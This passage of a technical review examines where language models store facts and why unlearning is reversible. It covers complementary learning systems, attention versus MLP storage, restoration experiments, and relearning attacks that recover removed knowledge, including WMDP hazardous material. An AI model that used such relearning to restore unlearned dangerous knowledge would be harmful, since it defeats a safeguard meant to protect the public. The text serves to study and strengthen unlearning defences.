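An adapter could count as fast because it can learn a new subject in an afternoon, or as slow because it can keep that subject for years.

### The context window as the fast component

James McClelland, who helped devise the theory, gave a talk called *Complementary Learning Systems in Brains and Machines* at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. In the abstract, he argues that today's AI systems also have complementary learning systems "in a sense". In slides for another talk, *Capturing Intelligence in Brains and Machines*, he gives a reason to compare the context window with the brain's fast learner. A language model fine-tuned on "Plato taught Aristotle" can name Plato's student but often can't name Aristotle's teacher, a failure called the reversal curse. If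 the sentence is in the context window, the model gets both right. McClelland notes that people don't seem to learn new facts directly in the neocortex either, but rely on a fast system in the medial temporal lobe.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, including McClelland, tested this difference in *Latent learning* (2025) with transformers trained from scratch. Latent learning means picking up information that is no use for the present task but may be useful for a later one. In one experiment, the training text contained many codebooks, each of which translated 40 input symbols into other symbols. Some pairs appeared in a codebook's definition but never in an exercise that used that codebook. The trained model could recite the definition, and it could encode a message with those pairs when the definition was in its context, but it scored close to zero when it had to encode from its weights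 alone.

The researchers then gave the model the relevant definition and some irrelevant documents before each question, and it did well. Because they chose the relevant document themselves, the experiment shows what a good fast store could contribute but does not show whether a model could search one. The benefit also depended on training. In a similar test with reversed relations, a model that had never seen a fact and its reverse in the same document got only about 12 percent right, even with retrieval. When a strong association pointed to the answer, the model could often answer from its weights alone.

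In the 1995 theory, the hippocampus was useful mainly because it could learn quickly without interference. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that storing whole episodes also lets a learner use an experience in ways nobody anticipated when it happened, whereas slow learning ties knowledge more closely to the task it was learned from.

If the context window is the fast component, lasting removal has to change the weights, because only the weights last beyond the session. An instruction not to discuss a topic removes no knowledge, even if the model always follows it. This is hard to dispute, but it gives a developer little guidance because it doesn't identify which weights to change. The methods in the relearning tests all changed weights, and the knowledge still came back. A model that recalled a fact from an earlier session with no change to its weights and no saved text would refute the mapping.

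The latent learning results lead to a riskier prediction. If the weights store a fact in the form the model practised, then a model that has learned the fact in both directions could unlearn the answer to "Whom did Plato teach?" and still know who taught Aristotle. Unlearning would have to cover every form the model learned in training. If removing one direction reliably removed the other, and neither returned after relearning, the weights would be storing facts in a more unified way than Lampinen and colleagues propose.

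### How attention stores two items

The context window can work as a memory because attention turns each token into something it can look up later. Three trained matrices, $W^K$, $W^V$ and $W^Q$, convert the vector at each position into a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. The key determines which queries will find the token, and the value is what they retrieve. (These values depend on the text, unlike the fixed value vectors of an MLP layer.) With all the keys so far as the columns of $K_t$ and the values as the columns of $V_t$, the output is

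$$y_t = V_t\,\mathrm{softmax}(K_t^\top q_t)$$

The product $K_t^\top q_t$ scores each earlier token by how well its key matches the query. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, exaggerating the differences between the scores.

Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, show what happens without the softmax. The order of multiplication no longer matters, so $V_t(K_t^\top q_t) = (V_t K_t^\top)q_t$, and the model can keep the single matrix $W_t = V_t K_t^\top$ instead of a growing list of keys and values. Each new token adds one term to it:

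$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = W_t q_t$$

In linear attention, $W_t$ acts as a weight matrix, but it starts at zero for each new text and changes with every token, while $W^K$, $W^V$ and $W^Q$ stay fixed after training.

Suppose that the first item has key $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and value $v_1 = (3, 1)$, and the second has key $k_2 = (0, 1)$ and value $v_2 = (0, 2)$. Writing them in turn gives

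$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query $(1, 0)$ now returns $(3, 1)$, and the query $(0, 1)$ returns $(0, 2)$. The matrix has learned both items exactly from one exposure each.

That works because the keys don't overlap. If the second key is $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the query $(1, 0)$ returns $(3, 2.2)$, which is the first value plus 0.6 of the second. The hippocampus avoids this kind of interference by giving each memory its own neurons.

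A model can reduce the interference by checking what is already stored under a key and writing only the difference:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Engineers call this the delta rule, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. At $\eta = 1$, with the same overlapping keys, the second item comes back exactly as $(0, 2)$, but storing it introduces an error in the first, which comes back as $(1.92, 1.84)$. Alternating the two items repeatedly would shrink both errors toward zero, much as interleaving protected the old facts in the penguin simulation.

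Softmax instead handles overlapping keys by making retrieval more selective. If we multiply the scores by 10 before applying softmax, the query $(1, 0)$ gives the first item a weight of 0.982 and returns about $(2.95, 1.02)$. However, the model has to keep every key and value, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

This selective lookup is the link that McClelland draws between transformers and the brain. A Hopfield network is a model of memory that stores a set of patterns and, when it receives a damaged or partial one, settles on the stored pattern closest to it. In the modern version, with the stored patterns as the columns of $X$ and the current state $\xi$, one step of settling is

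$$\xi_{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi)$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the choice sharper. The formula is the same as attention's if the patterns serve as both keys and values. A transformer that looks up a phrase in its context therefore performs a step of pattern completion, which memory researchers attribute to the hippocampus. *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (2025) uses a modern Hopfield network as the hippocampus and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, as the neocortex.

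### Attention as fast and MLP layers as slow

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classifies the parts of a network by how often they change. A follow-up, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), defines a part's update frequency as the number of times it changes while the slowest part changes once. If a fast matrix changes with each of the $L$ tokens in a text, and the slow weights change once per text, the matrix's frequency is $L$. *Nested Learning* gives attention a frequency of infinity and the MLP layers of a trained model a frequency of zero. Behrouz and colleagues compare the result to anterograde amnesia, HM's inability to form new lasting memories. A language model has the current text in its context and what it learned in training in its MLP layers, but nothing moves from the context into the MLP layers.

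"Attention" here can mean its temporary contents, the keys and values, which change with every token, or its trained matrices, which change only in training. *Nested Learning* itself puts the trained matrices on the same slow level as the MLP layers. If attention means only the temporary contents, this mapping is hard to distinguish from the one based on the context window. It adds only the claim that durable knowledge sits in the MLP layers rather than in attention's trained weights. Update frequency can't settle that claim, because it is about what the weights store.

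Some evidence supports distinguishing MLP layers from attention. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) found that, in a synthetic task, MLP layers tend to learn simple associations, such as which word usually follows another, while attention specializes in reasoning about the text at hand. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, 2025) tested transformers with different parts frozen at their random starting values and concluded that MLP layers are responsible for memorizing knowledge, though together with attention.

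But the division isn't fixed. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers without any MLP layers. Removing these layers without replacing them raised the prediction loss by 0.47 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), a large increase. When they used the freed parameters for more attention layers, the gap shrank to about 0.006 nats. The attention-only models did worse mainly where the text gave few clues and they had to rely on their weights. Because such cases are common on ordinary web pages, the researchers predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats there, and then measured 0.040.

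In their analysis of the weights, the query and key matrices settled in the first quarter of training, while the matrices that carry content kept developing for longer. Without MLP layers, this later development moved to the matrix through which attention writes to the residual stream, which suggests that the knowledge went there. The largest model had only 87 million parameters, so we don't know how far this holds for models thousands of times bigger. Attention does seem to have enough capacity to store facts, though. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) finds that a plain matrix and an MLP can each store a number of associations roughly proportional to its parameter count. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a theoretical model with one attention layer and no MLP stores facts about its subjects in that layer's weights.

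MLP layers can also be fast. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) froze attention and kept training some of the MLP layers while the model read a text, updating them about once every thousand tokens. They added a second MLP layer to each affected block and left it unchanged as "safe" storage for knowledge from pretraining. Their 3-billion-parameter model benefited from longer texts as much as a transformer with full attention did. In this model, MLP layers are both the fast component and the slow one. In an ordinary model, they are slow because nobody updates them during use.

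Engineers already rely on this mapping to protect knowledge. *Learning When to Attend* (2026) adapts models to texts of 128,000 tokens by training attention and the small normalization layers while freezing the MLP layers, which worked better than training everything. But attention's trained weights need protection too. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows that, in a simplified form of attention, fine-tuning all the weights can damage a model's ability to learn from examples in the context, while training only the value matrix preserves it. This ability is durable and general, as the contents of a slow component should be, yet it is stored in attention, which the mapping labels fast.

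The mapping implies that unlearning lasts only if it changes what the MLP layers store. RMU changes only MLP weights and is still easy to reverse, but this doesn't refute the mapping, because training can change how an MLP layer responds to a text without erasing what the layer stores. A better test would be unlearning that changes only the attention weights. If the mapping is right, this should be easy to undo, because the MLP layers would still store the knowledge. If attackers who could retrain the whole model failed to recover the knowledge, and the model was otherwise undamaged, durable knowledge could not be mainly in the MLP layers.

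### Recent changes as fast and pretrained weights as slow

The line can also run between old and new values of the same weights. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut proposed networks in which every connection has a slow weight and a fast one that add together. Low-rank adapters make the idea easy to apply to large models. *SlowFast-VGen* (2024), a system for generating long videos, uses

$$W' = W_{\text{slow}} + W_{\text{fast}}$$

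where $W_{\text{slow}}$ is the pretrained matrix and $W_{\text{fast}}$ is a temporary adapter that the system trains on the video as it goes along. It cites complementary learning systems as the model for this split. *Modeling Rapid Contextual Learning in the Visual Cortex* (2025) also treats adapters as fast weights. It uses them to imitate the way the visual cortex becomes sensitive to familiar images after about 25 viewings a day for a few days.

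Papers differ on whether adapters count as fast or slow, and the label depends on what they are compared with. Adapters change faster than pretrained weights but more slowly than the contents of a context window. *EVAF* (Han, 2026) calls the adapter the slow component because its system also has a working memory that changes much more often.

Applied to unlearning, this mapping gives a direct explanation of why knowledge returns. Write the unlearned weights as

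$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \Delta$$

The displacement $\Delta$ is then the fast component, added recently to slow weights that still contain the knowledge. Training that shrinks $\Delta$ should bring the knowledge back, even if the training text is unrelated. For the removal to last, the pretrained contribution would have to change.

The original weights and the change $\Delta$ remain separate only if they are stored separately, as with an adapter. Ordinary fine-tuning adds $\Delta$ to the original weights, so a weight that ends up at 0.31 has no separate old and new parts. Researchers can still measure the size and direction of the displacement. If knowledge came back just as easily after a large displacement as after a small one, whatever the direction, that would be evidence against the mapping. However, among the image classifiers of Siddiqui and colleagues,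 those that had moved further resisted relearning better. If the mapping is right, facts that a model learned recently should also be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger's results with invented birth years fit that prediction for two of the three methods they tried.

*Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a hint about whether the age of a weight's value matters more than the kind of layer it belongs to. A model was fine-tuned with one part held close to its pretrained state, then tested for general knowledge with MMLU. It scored 37.1 percent before fine-tuning and 37.5 percent after fine-tuning with only the final output layer held in place. Holding the attention patterns of the last four layers worked almost as well as holding those of the middle layers. If general knowledge depended on one kind of layer, protecting that layer should have helped most.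 But guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, so this model had little knowledge to lose, and the comparison seems to rest on a single training run.

### A memory built for the purpose

Some researchers would rather build the missing component than look for it. The oldest design is the fast-weight programmer, which dates from the early 1990s. One network learns slowly, by ordinary training, and what it learns is how to write the weights of a second network as the input arrives. Linear attention is the simplest example: $W^K$, $W^V$ and $W^Q$ make up the slow network, and $W_t$ is the fast one. As Irie and Gershman point out, many recent alternatives to standard attention are variations on this design. Several add a decay factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

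$$W_t = \lambda W_{t-1} + \eta\, v_t k_t^\top$$

Here $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, meaning how strongly one exposure is stored, and $\lambda$ separately sets how long the trace lasts. Whatever the value of $\eta$, half of the trace is gone after 69 tokens at $\lambda = 0.99$ and after 693 tokens at $\lambda = 0.999$.

Fast weights can be text. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, ICML 2026) treats a model's parameters as the slow weights and its prompts as the fast "weights", and alternates between training the two. A separate language model reads transcripts of the model's attempts, including the errors, and rewrites the prompts. The method keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems. The parameters then go through six updates of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, before the prompts change again.

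Reinforcement learning alone took three times as many steps as this fast-slow training to reach the same accuracy on two tasks, predicting the output of code and checking facts across several documents, and about 1.4 times as many on maths. Fast-slow training also changed the model's output probabilities less, with up to 70 percent less divergence from the original model on a standard measure. After training on maths with reinforcement learning alone, a model could hardly learn the fact-checking task, while one trained on maths with the fast-slow method learned it nearly as well as the original model. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which absorb task-specific lessons that would otherwise go into the weights.

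Han's EVAF tries to decide which experiences deserve to become permanent. Its working memory is a set of vectors placed before the text, and its slow store is an adapter on the attention weights. A gate sets the probability that an item passes from one to the other:

$$P_{\text{write}} = \sigma\big(k_v(V - \tau_v)\big)\,\sigma\big(k_s(S - \tau_s)\big)$$

$V$ is the emotional charge of the text according to an outside classifier, $S$ is how badly the model predicted the text, $\tau_v$ and $\tau_s$ are thresholds, $k_v$ and $k_s$ set how sharp the thresholds are, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. An item exactly at both thresholds has a 0.25 probability of passing. Typically, three to eight of 210 conversational turns passed. The system then briefly trained the adapter on those items mixed with older ones to imitate replay.

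In Han's reference runs on four models, each of the 22 updates made the admitted text easier for the model to predict. The models also got better at predicting the older items, but those items were part of the same training, so this is weak evidence of lasting memory. The effect on what the models wrote is less certain. GPT-2 reproduced traits from its stream of experience 54 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent without the system, but the result varied so much across four runs that it was not statistically significant. Looking up the stored text worked better for exact facts.

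Other designs have more than two speeds or assign a different kind of content to each speed. *Mela* (Chen, 2026) adds a memory with a high-frequency part for detail and a low-frequency part for the gist, which ties speed to content as the brain theory does. *Nested Learning* replaces each MLP layer with a chain of MLPs that update at different intervals. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such schedules as a spectrum rather than a fast and slow pair. *Complementary Learning Systems for Language Models* (Bommireddy, 2026) proposes keeping facts in an external database and using the weights only for skills.

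Predictions about unlearning can be most exact for a purpose-built memory, because its designer knows where each new item was stored. Removing an item permanently requires clearing that memory and every part into which the system has since consolidated the item. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, consolidation trains newly activated parameters in a slower block to reproduce what a faster block has learned, so clearing only the faster block afterwards would leave the item in the slower one. *Nested Learning* presents a similar redundancy as a strength, because when one block in the chain loses something, a slower block may still hold it and pass it back. That would help a model that has to keep learning, but it would also give unlearned knowledge another way to return.

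To test whether an item is stored only in the memory, one can clear the memory before any consolidation and compare the model with a baseline never trained on the item. If the model still recalls the item, or relearns it faster than the baseline learns it, the item had spread beyond the memory. Hazardous knowledge from pretraining is harder to deal with because it was in the base weights before the memory was attached, so clearing the memory doesn't remove it.

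## Where facts are stored and what unlearning changes

Knowledge from pretraining must be somewhere in a model's ordinary weights, and most researchers who have looked for facts there locate them in the MLP layers. If they are right, unlearning could change either what those layers store or only how the model uses the stored information. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that copy activations or weights from one model into another, and their results are easy to overinterpret.

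### The MLP layer as a memory

An MLP layer has two sets of weights, one that holds the value vectors and one that sets their coefficients. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and three colleagues compared the layer to a memory with keys and values:

$$M = f(W_K x)\,W_V = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position in the text, the rows of $W_K$ are the keys $k_i$, and the rows of $W_V$ are the value vectors $v_i$. The function $f$ turns negative numbers into zero or nearly zero. The coefficient $m_i$ is large when $x$ points in roughly the same direction as $k_i$, and the layer adds $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value vector favours the words that tend to follow that pattern.

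The keys and values in MLP layers stay the same for every text, unlike those in attention. Llama-2-7B has 32 MLP layers with 11,008 value vectors each, about 350,000 in all. Models of the Llama family use three matrices in each MLP layer instead of two. A "gate" matrix and an "up" matrix together produce the coefficients, while a "down" matrix holds the value vectors (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, *KUDA*, 2026). Researchers still compare MLP layers to a memory, though *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls this only one interpretation.

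If this account is correct, a fact can stop affecting the output without leaving the weights. Suppose that "The Eiffel Tower is in" produces the vector $x = (1, 1)$ and that one key is $(3, 2)$, so the coefficient is 5. If the value vector adds 2 to the score of "Paris" for each unit of the coefficient, the layer adds 10. If unlearning then moves the key to $(-3, 2)$, its product with $x$ is $-1$, so $f$ sets the coefficient to zero and the layer adds nothing. The value vector hasn't changed, and it will raise the score of "Paris" again once further training moves the key back.

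### What causal tracing finds

Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for the parts of a model that matter when it recalls a fact. It takes three runs. In the first, the model reads a prompt normally, and the tester records all its activations and the probability of the right answer. In the second, the tester adds noise to the input so that the model can no longer answer. The third run repeats the second, except that the tester puts one recorded activation back, such as the output of one MLP layer at one word. The effect of that activation is

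$$\mathrm{CE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

If noise lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.60 to 0.05 and the restored activation raises it to 0.35, the effect is 0.30.

In text models, tracing has mostly pointed to MLP layers at the words that name the subject. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also takes images. They corrupted the input by swapping one person's name or face for another's. For names, the MLP layers had their largest effect at the name itself, in layers 0 to 5. For faces, their effect peaked in layers 7 to 12, after the model had combined information from across the picture. Attention had the most effect later, at the last token before the answer. It looks as if the MLP layers retrieve facts about a person and attention then carries them to the position where the model produces its answer.

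But an activation can affect a model's answer even if the model stores the fact elsewhere. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, point out that replacing an activation also overwrites everything earlier layers contributed to it. The tester therefore can't tell whether a component retrieved the information or just passed it on.

This problem affects a result from SemEval-2025, a competition with a task of making OLMo models unlearn invented personal details and other texts. Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, traced 125 questions such as "What is Federica Azure's Social Security Number?" and concluded that layers 0 to 5 store the answers. But they restored the whole residual stream at a position rather than the output of an MLP layer. They also added the noise to the person's name, so restoring the stream at the name a few layers later largely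 undoes the noise before it can spread. We should therefore expect a strong effect in the early layers regardless of where the model stores the number.

Peter Hase and colleagues raised a more practical objection in 2023. They found that the layer with the largest tracing effect for a fact need not be the layer where editing that fact works best. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study that found a similar mismatch for unlearning. The mismatch makes tracing a poor guide to which weights to change. It is weaker evidence about where a fact is stored, because editing a layer that never held the old answer can still impose a new one.

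### Copying weights instead of activations

Copying weights is a better test of storage because weights don't depend on the question being asked. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on profiles of individuals, then copied some of the resulting weights into the base model, which lacked that knowledge. They measured how much more probable the right answers became. Copying only the MLP weights gave 79 percent of the gain from copying both MLP and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights gave 58 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent, so some of the knowledge must be available from either part.

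This comparison also favors MLP layers, because LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model has about twice as many MLP weights as attention weights. Per weight, attention did at least as well as MLP.

Nief and colleagues swapped weights more selectively. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films. As each model answered, they used the fine-tuned weights at some positions in the text and the original weights at the rest. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere except those positions was almost useless.

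In some cases either position was enough by itself. A model can add the facts to the residual stream when it reads the name, or look them up just before it answers. An unlearning method that blocked one of these routes might leave the other open. In Gemma and Llama 3, the second route depended on MLP layers in the last quarter of the model and on the output matrix that writes attention's results to the stream. Nief and colleagues were surprised at how much that matrix mattered.

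### The restoration experiments

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used a similar approach to find out what unlearning changes. They chose ten well-known concepts for each of two models, including Harry Potter and Star Wars for Llama-2-7B-chat and eBay and diabetes for OLMo-7B-Instruct. For each concept they took 6,000 passages from OLMo's pretraining data or, for Llama, from a replica of its pretraining data. They then trained the models to unlearn the concepts, using gradient difference and the preference method DPO.

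The researchers considered three reasons the model might have failed to answer after unlearning: changes to the coefficients in the MLP layers, to the value vectors, or to the output of attention. They tested each explanation by restoring that element from the original model, five consecutive layers at a time, and leaving the other two alone. Value vectors are weights, so they could be copied back directly. Coefficients and attention outputs exist only while a model is running, so for these the researchers copied activations from the original model.

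Their recovery score compares the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token:

$$\mathrm{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\text{restored},\ \text{original})}{\mathrm{MSE}(\text{unlearned},\ \text{original})}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two models' logits, averaged over 30 generated tokens and ten questions for each concept. A score of 1 means the restored model gives the same logits as the original, and 0 means restoration brought it no closer. If unlearning produced an MSE of 4 and restoration reduced it to 1, the score would be 0.75.

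| Element restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, from layer 15 onward | At least 0.3 |
| Attention outputs, from layer 27 onward | Above 0.4 |
| Coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

The pattern was similar in both models. Hong and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and changes how the model retrieves it. In a separate test of five unlearning methods, they found that the more a model's answers about the target changed, the more its answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the signs of the zodiac, changed too. A broad change in retrieval would explain that.

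### How much the scores prove

The near-zero score for value vectors is weak evidence that unlearning left them unchanged. In the Eiffel Tower example, unlearning reduced the coefficient to zero, so restoring the value vector adds $0 \times 2 = 0$ to the score of "Paris" whether or not unlearning had also wiped out that vector. Restoring the coefficient is more informative because it adds $5 \times 2 = 10$ if the value vector is intact and $5 \times 0 = 0$ if it was wiped out.

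The value-vector experiment rules out the possibility that damage to the value vectors in one small group of layers caused the whole failure. Coefficients depend on what earlier layers have added to the stream, so damage to the value vectors in layer 10 could distort the coefficients in layer 30. Restoring the damaged group should then have let the later coefficients recover by themselves, but the scores show that this didn't happen. However, Hong and colleagues never restored the value vectors in all 32 layers at once, so the experiment could have missed small changes spread across the whole model.

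A different weakness of the high scores is that the restored activations may contain the answer. When the original model is about to write "Hermione", the coefficients in its last layers presumably select value vectors that would favour that name in any context. Even if unlearning had erased every link between Hermione and Harry Potter from the earlier layers, restoring the last few layers' coefficients could still produce her name and a high score. That score would prove only that the model can write "Hermione". Attention outputs can carry the answer even more directly, because the tester adds them to the stream without using the unlearned model's attention weights.

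To measure how large this effect is, a tester could insert the original model's activations into a model that had never learned the facts and calculate the same score. If this baseline also reached 0.8, the unlearned model's score would be no evidence that the facts had survived. If it reached only 0.2, most of the 0.8 would have to come from something in the unlearned model's weights. Hong and colleagues report no such control. It would require another pretraining run for Harry Potter, but little compute for invented facts added by fine-tuning.

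The score also covers every possible next token, so it rises when restoration reverses a change in style or a general loss of fluency. It doesn't measure how many questions the model gets right.

The experiments therefore locate the differences in behaviour fairly well. They also suggest that the value vectors in the last layers still work, since the restored coefficients had to act through the unlearned model's own vectors. They are much weaker evidence that the earlier layers still store the facts. The relearning tests are better evidence for that, because the attacker has no access to the original model's activations.

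A more direct approach is to compare the weights before and after unlearning. Hong and colleagues did this for the normalization layers and the final matrix that turns vectors into logits, and found a cosine similarity above 0.999, but they give no figure for the value vectors. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark based on "concept vectors", weight vectors that each encode a particular concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly altered these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

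This is stronger evidence that unlearning leaves the store intact, because it doesn't depend on borrowed activations. It applies best to concepts that researchers can find in a recognizable vector. A fact spread over hundreds of vectors would be harder to check. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a related pattern in activations, where unlearning mainly changes the dominant components and leaves the minor ones as they were.

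### Unlearning one kind of weight at a time

Another way to compare MLP layers with attention is to let unlearning change only one of them. Agrawal and Huang did this on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, using a form of gradient difference for eight passes through the data. In the table, "completion" measures how closely the model reproduces a text, and "questions" is the share of exact answers. A good method scores low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

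| Weights trained | Forget: completion | Forget: questions | Retain: completion | Retain: questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0 | 0 | 0.743 | 0.341 | 0.391 |
| Layers 0–5, MLP and attention | 0.237 | 0.147 | 0.896 | 0.946 | 0.410 |
| Layers 0–5, attention only | 0.542 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.472 |
| Layers 0–5, MLP only | 0.467 | 0.292 | 0.952 | 0.839 | 0.477 |

Training the MLP layers removed far more answers than training attention did. Both lowered MMLU from about 0.51 in the original model, but training the MLP layers lowered it slightly less. It also removed more of the answers the model was supposed to keep. OLMo, like LLaVA, has twice as many MLP weights as attention weights, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

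The comparison can't show that layers 0 to 5 are special, because Agrawal and Huang did not train a matching group of later layers. They also did not try to relearn the facts afterwards, which the test proposed in the previous section requires. In that test, attention-only unlearning should be easy to undo if the MLP layers hold the knowledge.

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) included that step in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, which develops a defence against relearning. They compared different matrices in three small models, the largest with 1 billion parameters. For each choice, they searched automatically for good settings, unlearned, gave every model the same amount of relearning, and measured how badly it still predicted the forgotten text. They rejected runs that harmed performance on other material too much.

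The best target was the first MLP matrix or, in Llama-type models, the gate matrix. Attention's value and output matrices and the MLP's up matrix were also reasonable targets. Changing attention's query and key matrices, or the MLP matrix that holds the value vectors, disrupted general performance so much that it was better to leave them unchanged.

Sondej and colleagues explain this in a way that fits well with the view that facts are in the value vectors, although the result at first seems to conflict with it. The first matrix helps set the coefficients, and training changes a value vector in proportion to its coefficient. Once unlearning has pushed a coefficient to zero on some text, ordinary training on that text can no longer change either the value vector or its key. In the Eiffel Tower example, a model with the key at $(-3, 2)$ could be trained on the same sentence many times without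 the key moving back.

If that is right, the matrix that best resists relearning is the one that is best at switching units off, and the value vectors may still hold the facts. The units are not fully off, because Llama's activation function lets a little signal through for most negative inputs. A different text may also produce a positive coefficient and make the whole unit trainable again.

Fang and colleagues made the opposite choice in KUDA, changing only the matrix that holds the value vectors. They selected layers by causal tracing and filtered out changes that would affect the retain set. They report almost complete removal of the WMDP material with a 1.7 percent loss of general performance. Both choices of matrix can succeed, much as we would expect from Hase's objection.

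Attention is harder to alter selectively. *MAAT* (2026) found that pruning 1 percent of the dimensions in attention's matrices strongly suppressed the forget set but badly damaged retained knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025), an automatic method for choosing which weights to unlearn picked more of them from MLP layers. This agrees with the usual view, but Boglioni and colleagues warn that such evidence can be circular, because one method for locating knowledge can't be used to check another when nobody knows the true location.

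### Facts in known locations

To get around this, Boglioni and colleagues decided in advance where the facts would be stored. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Weights in both attention and MLP layers were eligible, except those in the last two blocks.

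They then unlearned three of the groups and checked whether the right weights had changed. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set shows more sign of change than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO suppressed the facts best of the ordinary methods they tested, but it scored only 0.515 on this measure. Plain gradient difference scored 0.915 when they specified which weights to change.

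The informed version also resisted attack better when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times for each forgotten profile. It leaked the fewest email addresses, while two methods that choose their own target layers leaked a large share. But SimNPO did just as well as the informed version on phone numbers and driver's licences. Precise changes to the right weights seem to help, but a method can resist a modest attack without them.

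The experiment also shows that a transformer can store facts in arbitrary weights scattered across the attention and MLP layers. Any concentration of facts in the MLP layers must therefore come from ordinary training and could vary from model to model.

In ordinary transformers, the MLP layers probably hold most durable factual knowledge, with a smaller and overlapping share in attention, especially in its output matrix. The weight transplants are the best evidence for this, but they used facts added by fine-tuning. Repeating them for pretraining knowledge would be hard because it would require an otherwise similar model without that knowledge. Researchers agree much less about which MLP layers matter, since different experiments have pointed to layers 0 to 5, layers 8 to 15 and the last quarter of the model. We can be more certain that common unlearning methods leave much of the stored knowledge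 in place, wherever it is, because the relearning tests and the measurements of concept vectors independently support this.

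## Why relearning a few items can restore the rest

Training a language model on some of the facts it has unlearned can bring back other, unrelated ones. It is not obvious why this happens, even if unlearning leaves all of those facts in the weights. Researchers studying small neural networks found the same effect in the 1980s and explained it with geometry simple enough to work through by hand. The simplest version of that geometry also predicts how much should come back, but language models recover far more than it predicts.

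### A hundred random associations

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) studied the networks mentioned earlier, in which every connection has a slow weight and a fast weight that are added together. Both weights respond to the same errors. The fast one changes more quickly but shrinks by 1 percent after every update, so after long training nearly all the knowledge is in the slow one.

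Hinton and Plaut's network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. It learned 100 associations, each linking one random string of ten 0s and 1s to another. After 1,300 passes through the set, it gave the correct output for every one. Hinton and Plaut then trained it on 5 new random associations for 400 passes without rehearsing the old ones, which made it less accurate on the original 100.

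Finally, they retrained the network on part of the original set, 50 associations in one run and 10 in another. During the first few passes, the omitted associations improved almost as much as the retrained ones, even when they retrained only 10 and left out 90. This happened even though the strings were random.

They compare this to correcting a blurred photograph. Suppose you take a sharp picture of a computer screen, and then someone moves the camera and changes the focus. You could take a blurred picture of the same screen, work out what correction turns it into the sharp one, and apply that correction to any other blurred picture from the same camera. One known picture is enough because the blur affects all of them in the same way.

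In the network, the 5 new associations act as the blur, because each old association depends on many connections and the new training shifts all of them. Retraining on a few old associations pushes those connections back toward their earlier values, which helps every other association that uses them. The fast weights make this correction temporary. They cancel the recent change, and when they decay, the 5 new associations return. But Hinton and Plaut note that their analysis applies equally to a network with only ordinary weights, which is what a standard language model has.

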